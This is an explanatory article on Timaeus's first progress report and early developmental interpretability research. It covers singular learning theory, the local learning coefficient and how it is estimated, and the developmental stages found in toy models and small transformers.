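# "Timaeus's First Four Months" and the early results of developmental interpretability

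## The report and the theory behind it

*Timaeus's First Four Months* is the first progress report of Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation that studies how neural networks acquire their internal structure during training. Jesse Hoogland, the group's executive director, and colleagues published it on the forum LessWrong on 28 February 2024. Its results belong to two connected areas, singular learning theory (SLT) and developmental interpretability. SLT, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Researchers in developmental interpretability try to understand a network by studying how its structure forms.

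Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Announcing Timaeus*, had introduced the group on 22 October 2023. It started with a grant of $142,000, and Timaeus credited its research agenda to Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne whose group did much of the work in the report. By February 2024 the team had six members. (Murfet later joined: a hiring notice from Timaeus in spring 2026 lists Murfet as director of research.)

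The report opens with two doubts the group had about its own programme. The first was whether SLT is useful in deep learning. The mathematics was solid, but nobody knew whether researchers could estimate its central quantities in networks of a useful size, or whether its predictions held there. The second was whether structure in neural networks forms through abrupt reorganisations, called phase transitions. Nobody knew how common these were or how to detect them.

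As evidence that SLT is useful, the group reported that researchers can accurately estimate its central quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), in simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters. Changes in the LLC also matched transitions in toy models and in language models of up to 3 million parameters. The group found that structure formed in discrete steps in the systems it had examined. Some of those steps were slow when measured in training time, so it began to call them developmental stages instead of phase transitions. It expected enough structure to form this way to make the approach viable, but not all of it.

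These answers come from four papers. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the LLC and a method for estimating it in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, first circulated as *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) looked for transitions in a network small enough to analyse by hand. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau (2024) tested the estimates on large networks in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) followed two small transformers through training, and its journal version is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to the report, the Lau and Chen papers were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus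 launched.

### Singular models

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong those outputs are. The loss landscape is a map in which each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly estimates the downhill direction from a small random batch of data and takes a short step that way.

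In neural networks, the bottom of this landscape contains many equally low points, unlike a bowl, which has only one lowest point. For example, a toy network might multiply its input x by one weight and then by another, so that its output is w1·w2·x. Doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves every output unchanged, because the output depends only on the product of the weights. The settings that compute a given function therefore form a curve, and a parameter can move along it without changing the loss. This freedom to move with little or no effect on the loss is called degeneracy, and some places in the landscape have more of it than others. In the toy network, there is more where both weights are zero, because either weight can change on its own without changing the output, although changing both does change it.

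Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions (the precise condition concerns the Fisher information matrix). A model that isn't regular is called singular, and neural networks are far from regular.

This is why the number of parameters is a poor measure of a network's complexity. In a regular model, each parameter holds its own piece of information, but the toy network has two weights and only one quantity to set. Lau and colleagues cite pruning and distillation as practical evidence that a network's size doesn't determine how much information it holds. Engineers can delete many weights from a trained network (pruning) or train a smaller one to imitate it (distillation). A parameter count is also the same for every solution a network could reach, so it can't track how the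 network's complexity changes during training.

### The local learning coefficient

What Lau and colleagues count instead is settings that are nearly good enough. Choose a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. A large volume is easy to find, so it takes few bits to specify, and in that sense the solution is simple. The trouble is that V(ε) depends on an arbitrary choice of ε. The LLC gets round this by describing how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. Watanabe's work supplies the general form for small ε:

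V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that controls a slower, logarithmic correction. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ. A lower λ means a more degenerate, and so simpler, solution.

For the two-parameter loss w1² + w2², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area π·ε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, so λ = 1, and halving ε halves the area.

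For w1²·w2⁴ the loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross with thin arms. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4 and halving ε divides the area by only 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. At ε = 0.0001 the cross covers 19 per cent of the square and the disc covers less than 0.01 per cent, although both models have two parameters.

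λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. It is one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for the cross. The toy network from earlier, trained to output zero on every input, has a loss proportional to w1²·w2². It has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, because the two arms of its cross are equally wide and their overlap contributes the logarithm.

For a regular model with d parameters, the loss landscape curves upward in every direction and λ = d/2, so counting parameters is enough to find λ in this special case. Murfet gives an intermediate case in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview. If a model has ten parameters but its loss is a sum of only eight squares, two directions are free and λ = 8/2 = 4. Counting free directions gives the correct λ in that example, but not at the point where the arms of the cross meet.

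An older method measures the breadth of a minimum by its curvature, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) reject this method for singular models in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, and the examples above support them. At the origin, all second derivatives of w1²·w2² and w1²·w2⁴ are zero, yet the first function has λ = 1/2 and the second has λ = 1/4. The LLC also stays the same when a model is rewritten in different variables through any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Researchers cannot calculate λ for most real networks, so they estimate it by sampling parameter settings near the trained one.

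### Free energy and Bayesian phase transitions

The LLC matters in SLT because it affects Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner begins with some weight on every parameter setting and, after seeing n data points, multiplies each weight by e^(−n·L), where L is that setting's average loss on the data. Settings that predicted badly lose weight. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The total weight of the settings in a region determines that region's share of the posterior, and the negative logarithm of this total is the region's free energy, F. Low free energy means a large share of the posterior.

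A rough calculation connects this to volume. Near a minimum with loss L, a setting whose loss is higher by 10/n has its weight cut by a further factor of e^10, about 22,000. Only settings within roughly 1/n of the minimum contribute much. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−n·L) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

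Watanabe proved the full version under some technical conditions, with remaining terms that grow more slowly than log n.

So a region can hold a large share of the posterior because it fits the data well (low L) or because it is roomy (low λ). The balance shifts with n, since n·L grows in proportion to the data while log n grows much more slowly. In an invented example, region A is simple and inaccurate (L = 0.10, λ = 2), and region B is complex and accurate (L = 0.05, λ = 5).

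| Data points, n | F of region A | F of region B | Odds in the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 28.0 | about 6,700 to 1 for A |
| 300 | 41.4 | 43.5 | about 8 to 1 for A |
| 400 | 52.0 | 50.0 | about 8 to 1 for B |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 84.5 | about 5 trillion to 1 for B |

With 100 points, B's better fit lowers its free energy relative to A's by 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, while its extra complexity raises it by 3 × log 100, or 13.8. With 1,000 points, the fit lowers it by 50 and the complexity raises it by only 20.7. The two effects are equal when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, here 3 / 0.05 = 60, which gives n of about 352. As n passes that number, nearly all the weight moves from A to B, even though neither region has changed.

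Chen and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition. At a critical number of data points, the posterior switches from favoring one region to favoring another. With several regions, there can be a series of transitions, each to a region with lower loss and higher λ. A regular model with a single best setting has no such transitions, because its posterior only narrows around that setting. Chen and colleagues caution that the formula holds for large n. At small n, the terms it leaves out can move a crossing or determine whether there is one, so predicted transitions need to be checked by experiment.

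### From Bayesian learning to training

Unlike Bayesian updating, SGD keeps a single parameter setting and adjusts it to lower the loss, usually on a fixed set of data, so training increases the number of steps and not the sample size n. As Chen and colleagues point out, there is no necessary relation between transitions in the posterior and transitions during SGD training. The posterior can shift from one region to another while a ridge of high loss between them keeps SGD from ever crossing. Murfet told AXRP that the step from one process to the other had no rigorous justification, and that it yields a prediction to test. It is therefore a hypothesis that a network in training passes from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones for the reasons just given.

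Theorists have narrowed the gap since 2024 but haven't closed it. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late phase of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, for reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a softened version of the Bayesian posterior, corrected for which places SGD can reach.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, notes that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to favour singular solutions, then derives a possible mechanism. In Larsson's model, gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction wanders along the set of zero-loss solutions, with a pull towards the more degenerate parts. For example, the zero-loss set of w1²·w2⁴ is a cross with λ = 1/2 on one arm and λ = 1/4 on the other. A particle that starts on the first arm should drift until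 it hits the second and then stay there. The noise in real SGD is less even, and the argument excludes networks with non-analytic activations. Larsson also does not prove that the noisy process converges to the limit he describes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, asks them the wider question of which algorithm training picks out when many would fit the same data.

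The founders of developmental interpretability knew about this gap when they made their case. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) conjectured that most of the changes during training that the deep learning literature calls phase transitions are also phase transitions in the sense of SLT. They thought so because both processes depend on the same loss landscape.

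Mechanistic interpretability, the older approach, usually takes a finished network and tries to break it down into features and the circuits that connect them, which is hard because everything is present at once. If structure arrives in discrete transitions, developmental interpretability would let researchers study it one piece at a time, by detecting when each transition happens and finding which weights changed. Hoogland and colleagues also hoped that developers who saw a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness begin to form could intervene or abort the training run. John Wentworth, commenting on the essay, thought they had undersold this use in safety. He argued that people can see where a model is heading between transitions, because it changes slowly then, but that such extrapolation fails at the transitions themselves.

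All of this depends on the "if", and the essay lists ways it could turn out false or useless. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually, or too frequent to sort through. Each might involve most of the network, making it about as hard to interpret as the whole. Or the structures might form in clean steps, but understanding them might still not explain the whole network. The plan was to spend the first six months on sanity checks, collecting known examples of transitions during training and analysing each with the tools of SLT. That required a usable estimate of the LLC in networks where nobody can calculate it by hand.

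## Measuring the local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by rearranging the free energy formula, F ≈ n·L + λ·log n, into λ ≈ (F − n·L) / log n. The obstacle is F, which sums over every setting in the region. Watanabe showed in 2013 that an average can replace it. The average runs over a softened posterior, in which a setting with loss L has weight e^(−nβ·L), with β = 1/log n instead of the usual β = 1. To leading order, the mean of n·L over this distribution equals F. Writing w* for the trained setting, the estimate becomes

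λ̂ = nβ · (mean loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

The factor nβ is needed to recover λ from the mean excess loss. Suppose the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε is proportional to ε^λ. The volume in a thin shell at excess loss ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1). If each shell is weighted by e^(−nβ·ε), the mean excess loss is λ/(nβ).

### Taking one estimate

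Lau and colleagues sample the settings using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added.

1. Start at w* and record the loss there.
2. Draw a small batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss on it.
3. Move the parameters a little way downhill, pull them slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
4. Record the loss on the batch, then repeat from step 2, usually for thousands of steps.
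5. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The move in step 3 is

Δw = (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w* − w)] + noise of variance η

where η is the step size and γ is the strength of the pull. The pull comes from a quadratic penalty, (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖², which keeps the sampler from wandering off to some other solution. Noise pushes the parameters up the slopes around w*. In a degenerate region they can move a long way before the loss rises much, so the mean excess loss is small and so is the estimate. Each step costs about as much as a step of SGD.

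In an invented example, a network has 5,000 parameters and n = 100,000 data points, so log n is 11.5, β is 0.087 and nβ is about 8,690. The loss at w* is 0.5000, and the sampled settings have a mean loss of 0.5230. The estimate is 8,690 × 0.0230, or about 200, whereas a regular model of the same size would have λ = 2,500. Because nβ is large, an error of only 0.001 in the mean loss shifts this estimate by about 9.

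### How bad settings spoil the estimate

Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler has not spread out by the end of the run, so the mean loss and the estimate are both too low. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that in the extreme case the sampler barely moves from w* and the estimate is close to zero. If the step size is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate, or the chain diverges and returns no number.

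To catch such errors, Lau and colleagues borrow a test from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA computes each gradient on the full dataset and rejects some proposed steps to correct for numerical error. SGLD rejects nothing, but a researcher can still calculate how often MALA would have accepted its steps. Lau and colleagues recommend an average between 0.90 and 0.95. (Their appendix advises a larger step size when the average falls below that range. This looks like a slip, since a low rate is a sign of numerical error and larger steps make the error worse.)

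Chain length is easier to judge, because the recorded loss climbs at first and should then level off. If the chain in the invented example ended while the loss was still rising, with a mean loss of only 0.5115, the estimate would be 100 instead of 200. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. In their tests on deep linear networks, they discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain.

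The penalty is a compromise. With γ too small, the sampler can drift into a region where the loss is lower than at w*, and the estimate turns negative, although an LLC cannot be. With γ too large, the penalty drowns out the shape of the loss landscape. In a bowl with curvature h in some direction, that direction should add 1/2 to the estimate, but with the penalty it adds only

1/2 · nβh / (nβh + γ)

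With the invented network's nβ of 8,690 and γ = 1, a direction contributes half its full share or less to the estimate when its curvature is below about 0.0001. With γ = 100, the cut-off rises to about 0.01, and many more directions may fall below it. This effect appears in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, where repeated estimates on one trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of γ at several step sizes. An LLC estimate is therefore hard to interpret without its sampler settings.

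The theory assumes a region with a hard boundary, which the penalty only approximates. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still converges to the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

### Tests against known values

There was little evidence that the first version of the method was accurate. It had recovered the true coefficient only in toy models with two parameters. In networks of about 2 million parameters, it gave similar estimates from run to run, which showed that the estimates were stable but not that they were correct. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) set out to test the method's accuracy in larger models.

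Their main test used deep linear networks, which multiply an input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate, like that of the toy network with two weights. Deep linear networks are also the most realistic setting in which the true learning coefficient is known. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for it from the layer widths and the rank of the product of the matrices, meaning the number of independent directions in the product's output.

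Furman and Lau generated networks in six size classes, with random depths, widths and weights. They reduced the rank of each weight matrix to a random value with 50 per cent probability, generated data from the resulting network, and ran SGLD starting from the weights that had produced the data.

| Parameters (approx.) | Layers | Layer widths | Step size | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
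| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range. They also did so when Furman and Lau first trained a network with SGD and took the estimate at the solution it found, as a researcher would have to do in practice.

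The comparison is inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, while SGLD measures the LLC at one of them. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but did not know whether they were. They also had to tune the sampler separately for each size class, and some chains still diverged. The largest classes include fewer networks because of those failures and limits on computing power.

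The second test used a small network with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero. The network had ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty neurons. Nobody knows its true LLC, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA on datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates, and SGLD needed far less computation on the larger datasets. This shows that small batches do little harm to the estimates in such a network, though both methods could share an error.

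The third test checked whether the estimate stays the same when a network's parameters change but its outputs don't. In a ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Some older measures of flatness fail this test. Furman and Lau varied the number over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant up to sampling error. Plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps, so they set each layer's step size by hand from the known rescaling factor. The result therefore shows that the estimate can be invariant when the sampler suits the landscape, but a researcher with an ordinary trained network has no such factor for setting the step sizes.

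Furman and Lau also estimated the LLC of deep linear networks during training. The LLC belongs to a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one, so they replaced the correct outputs in the dataset with the network's own current outputs. This makes the network's current parameters a perfect solution. The estimate rose in steps as the network learned maps of higher and higher rank, and each rise matched a drop in the training loss. But this procedure measures the complexity of the function the network computes at that moment, and it samples a different landscape from the one SGD is descending. Without the substitution, an estimate can be read as the true LLC only near a local minimum. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states the same limit.

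Timaeus's progress report is consistent with most of this. It claimed accurate estimates only for deep linear networks. For much larger nonlinear models, Timaeus saw "a good chance" that estimation could be "scaled usefully", which is a weaker claim than accuracy. Furman and Lau wrote that accuracy in nonlinear networks can't be assessed until mathematicians derive the true values. But the report omits two caveats, the mismatch between global and local values and the need to tune the estimator for each model size.

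### A use that needs only comparisons

Even without knowing the true values, researchers can compare estimates between similar networks. In the later version of their paper, Lau and colleagues compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled images. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of each previous step into the next) went with a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on test images. Most of the networks reached the same training loss, zero, but their estimated LLCs still differed.

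Lau and colleagues kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of runs, so the comparison is fair in that respect. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, and report that these were too rare to change the curves. The result is consistent with the idea that these training settings favour simpler solutions and that simpler solutions generalise better. It doesn't test those two claims separately, because each setting changed the LLC and the accuracy together.

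Absolute LLC estimates call for more caution. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of only about 1,000 for a ReLU network with about 1.9 million parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the estimate hardly varied over 80 training runs. Real degeneracy could explain such a low value, but so could the short chains (400 steps) and the strong penalty (γ = 100). With 60,000 training images, this penalty at least halves the contribution of any direction with curvature below about 0.02, so the true value may be much higher.

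### Better samplers

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) pointed out that the earlier tests had relied on Aoyagi's formula, which gives a global value. That value is only a lower bound on the LLC at the chosen solution, so an estimate that matched it exactly could have been too low. Using newer mathematics by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, they constructed solutions of deep linear networks whose LLC they could calculate. They did this for the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but for more typical solutions the calculation was feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters.

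Researchers compared five samplers. Two were adaptive versions of SGLD, which use the rules of the training methods RMSProp and Adam to adjust each parameter's step size to the size of its recent gradients. At the most degenerate solutions, every sampler could get the average right at some step size, but a large share of plain SGLD's chains diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive versions worked over a wider range of step sizes, varied less and more often ranked the networks correctly by LLC. Correct ranking matters most when researchers follow changes during training.

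Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to impossible values, while the Adam version's estimates get worse gradually. RMSProp also gave consistent curves over training for an attention head of a small language model, while plain SGLD did not. The true value was unknown in that test, so they could check only whether the estimates were consistent.

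No sampler was best in every case. In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical solutions, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Two momentum-based samplers did best across both kinds of solution in these networks, but were less accurate than the adaptive ones at the most degenerate solutions of larger networks. This matters for developmental interpretability because a network may pass through regions of different degeneracy during training, so part of a rise or fall in the estimate could come from a change in the sampler's error.

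Deep linear networks are also an easier case than they look, because their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that leave the set of solutions, as in Murfet's example with eight squares and λ = 4. Other models can have lower values. For example, the loss w1²·w2⁴ has λ = 1/4 where its thin arms cross. No deep linear network has this kind of degeneracy, so success in these tests doesn't guarantee success on models that do.

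Theory also does not yet explain why the method works. Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution usually assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. For a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates that assumption when N is greater than one. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the success of sampling near a single solution as an open problem.

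Later work has made tuning more systematic, but it still requires judgment. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) first ran the sampler on a deep linear network and kept the ranges of settings that reproduced its known LLC. RMSProp again worked better than plain SGLD. When the LLC isn't known in advance, researchers usually still have to search for settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same kind of sampler to measure how a model responds to changes in its data. It tried combinations of step size, γ and nβ until one gave healthy loss curves at every selected point in training. It tuned nβ along with the other settings instead of fixing it through β = 1/log n, and left the robustness of the whole procedure to future work.

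### Billions of parameters

In its review of 2024, Timaeus announced that it had scaled its techniques, including LLC estimation, to models with billions of parameters. It gave three reasons this was feasible. Splitting the model and data across processors, as developers do in training, kept memory use manageable. Rules borrowed from RMSProp made the settings easier to choose. The number of samples needed grew much more slowly than model size, and a few hundred draws from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements.

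The announcement names no model of that size and gives no estimates from one, so its claim rests on Timaeus's own account of its experience. That account is evidence that the computation is repeatable and takes a manageable amount of compute, but not that the estimates are accurate. Published work used smaller models. Hitchcock and Hoogland cited models of up to 100 million parameters when they described how researchers had used LLC estimates to interpret language models. Timaeus also acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

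*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) checks LLC estimates in a different way, by comparing them with how far models can be compressed. It uses Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and compression methods that include quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, and factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. A more degenerate model should tolerate more compression. The estimates correlated closely with compressibility, in some cases linearly. This ties the LLC to something engineers can measure independently, although the correlation would be the same if every estimate were too low by the same factor.

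## From phase transitions in a toy model to stages in transformers

Chen and colleagues studied a network with 18 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the loss and, for some solutions, the exact LLC. It comes from the Toy Model of Superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues built in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The network is an autoencoder, meaning that it tries to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Six numbers go in, the narrow layer has two dimensions, and six numbers come out:

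f(x) = ReLU(WᵀW·x + b)

W has six columns, one for each input feature, each an arrow in the plane. The vector b holds a bias for each output. Every training example has a single non-zero feature, with a random size between 0 and 1. The network does well if the arrows point far enough apart that one feature doesn't switch on another's output.

### Five corners or six

Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, places where its slope is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The sixth arrow has zero length and its bias is negative, so the network always outputs zero for that feature. In the 6-gon, every feature has its own corner. The 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon (0.04819 compared with 0.06874) but a higher λ (8.5 compared with 7).

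In both cases, λ is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows together changes no output, so 17 of the 18 directions count at the 6-gon and λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the unused arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also change slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

The 6-gon fits better and the 5-gon is simpler, so the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the second to the first as data accumulates. Their free energies are equal when

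0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75

The left side is the 6-gon's advantage in fit, and 1.5·log n is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constant comes from the prior, the weight that the Bayesian learner gives each setting of the parameters before seeing data. Chen and colleagues used a normal distribution centred on zero, which favours small parameters and so counts against the 6-gon, with its longer arrows and larger biases. The solution is n = 601. According to the formula, the 5-gon is about 34 times as probable as the 6-gon at n = 400, while the 6-gon is about 39 times as probable at n = 800.

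To check this, they drew samples from the posterior at different values of n, with ten datasets for each, and sorted the samples by number of corners and positive biases. The switch appeared between n = 600 and n = 700, which agrees well with the prediction, but the agreement depends on the constant. Without it, the predicted switch would come at about 445. Chen and colleagues say that such constants are not well understood, and they assumed that the prior supplies most of the difference. Their sorting became unreliable below n = 400, so they put little weight on any match there.

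### What SGD did instead

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 data points. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at values matching the losses of known polygons, and then dropped. The estimated LLC jumped at each drop. In one typical run, the network went from one kind of 4-gon to another and then to the 5-gon. They had started the runs near high-loss 4-gons to make such steps easier to see, but only seven of the runs they show from 30 random seeds had a transition.

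They call these steps dynamical transitions and propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: if SGD moves from one solution to another, then there is also a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions at some number of data points. The hypothesis doesn't imply that every Bayesian transition has a matching dynamical one. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the Bayesian transition they had confirmed by sampling, never appeared in SGD training. They suggest that SGD may be able to make this switch but is very unlikely to do so at any given step.

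For each transition they observed, Chen and colleagues checked whether the free energy curves of the two solutions cross. For example, the curves for the step from a 4-gon to the 5-gon cross at about n = 380. They found likely crossings for all but two of the transitions. For those two, the crossing would come at such a small n that whether it occurs depends on the constants. Some of the learning coefficients they used were estimates.

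The test is less demanding than it sounds because, if we ignore the constants, a step to lower loss has a Bayesian counterpart whenever λ rises. The hypothesis is then mostly that λ rises when SGD lowers the loss. A step in which both the loss and λ fall would count against it.

### Finding stages in transformers

Nobody can list the critical points of larger networks in advance. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore first used the LLC curve to find the transitions, then looked for what had changed. Their 2025 revision, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, keeps the same stage boundaries.

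They trained two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier parts of a text. It trained for 50,000 steps on a sample of the Pile, a large text collection. The other had about 50,000 parameters and trained for 500,000 steps on regression problems. In each problem, the model receives pairs of inputs x and outputs y, where y is t·x plus noise for some hidden vector t, and has to predict the next y. Because t differs between problems, the model has to infer it from the examples in the input. This is in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using its input, without any change to its weights. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had found in 2022 that language models acquire this ability rather suddenly.

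Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many points during training, smoothed the curve, and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They drew a boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero, and called the period between two such plateaus a developmental stage. The result depends on the researcher's choice of checkpoint spacing, amount of smoothing and how small a slope counts as a plateau, but the rest of the procedure requires no judgment.

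| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |

In LM1 the language model learned bigrams, that is, which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which. In LM2 it learned common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Python". These depend on the order of the tokens, which the model gets from a component called the positional embedding.

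The induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning, formed during stages LM3 and LM4. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later appears again, the circuit predicts B. Previous-token heads in the first layer record which token came before each token. Induction heads in the second layer use that record to find the token that followed A last time. For example, once "Dursley" had appeared in a text, the model could complete the name from its first token.

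Hoogland and colleagues looked for these changes after drawing the boundaries, and with enough metrics, something will change during any long stretch of training. A metric whose trend changes at a boundary is therefore the most convincing evidence. The model's predictions were closest to pure bigram statistics around the end of LM1. At the same boundary, removing the positional embedding began to hurt performance, after making almost no difference before. The induction circuit fits its stages less neatly. Its heads began to work together in LM2, before their attention patterns changed, and the previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM4.

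LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, although LM5 split into smaller stages in three of them.

It is less certain how far the estimates measure degeneracy. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used a strong penalty (γ = 100) and a small nβ of 21.7, which they derived from the batch size instead of the dataset size. With those values, the penalty at least halves the contribution of any direction with curvature below about 4.6. Well below that level, a direction's contribution is nearly proportional to its curvature, so the estimate partly measures sharpness, which the LLC was supposed to improve on.

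In the regression model, the estimated LLC behaved differently from two standard measures of curvature, which is reassuring. The curvature measures revealed only one of the model's four stage boundaries, and from about step 20,000 they fell while the estimated LLC was still rising. But the penalty was much weaker relative to nβ in that model, so the result may not carry over to the language model.

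Hoogland and colleagues also applied the estimator away from minima of the loss. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a March 2024 post accompanying the paper, calls this use of the LLC "a slight sleight of hand". Its working hypothesis is that the model is at a critical point for some part of the data. Hoogland and colleagues report that a strong enough penalty gives stable estimates throughout training, but they leave the explanation to future work.

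### When the LLC falls

The regression model also went through five stages. In LR1, the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict roughly zero for everything, which is the best prediction for a model that ignores the examples. In LR2, until step 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and the loss fell by 2.21 while the estimated LLC rose by 149.

The LLC then reversed direction, falling by 12.3 in LR3 (to step 126,000) and by 44.1 in LR4 (to step 320,000), while the loss kept falling slightly, by 0.07 and 0.05. The LLC rose slightly in LR5, where Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change. The same five stages appeared with all five seeds.

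During LR3 and LR4, many of the weights in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, went to zero. The model came to read its answer from a handful of internal dimensions. Many other parameters can then change without affecting the output, so Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse explains part of the fall. The simpler model was also more fragile. It kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. (The 2024 version described this as "overfitting" to the input distribution.)

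Hoogland and colleagues have no such account of LM3. The fall was small, at 1.57, but the stage appeared in every seed. They suggest it may involve interactions between attention heads, and the companion post says it "remains mysterious".

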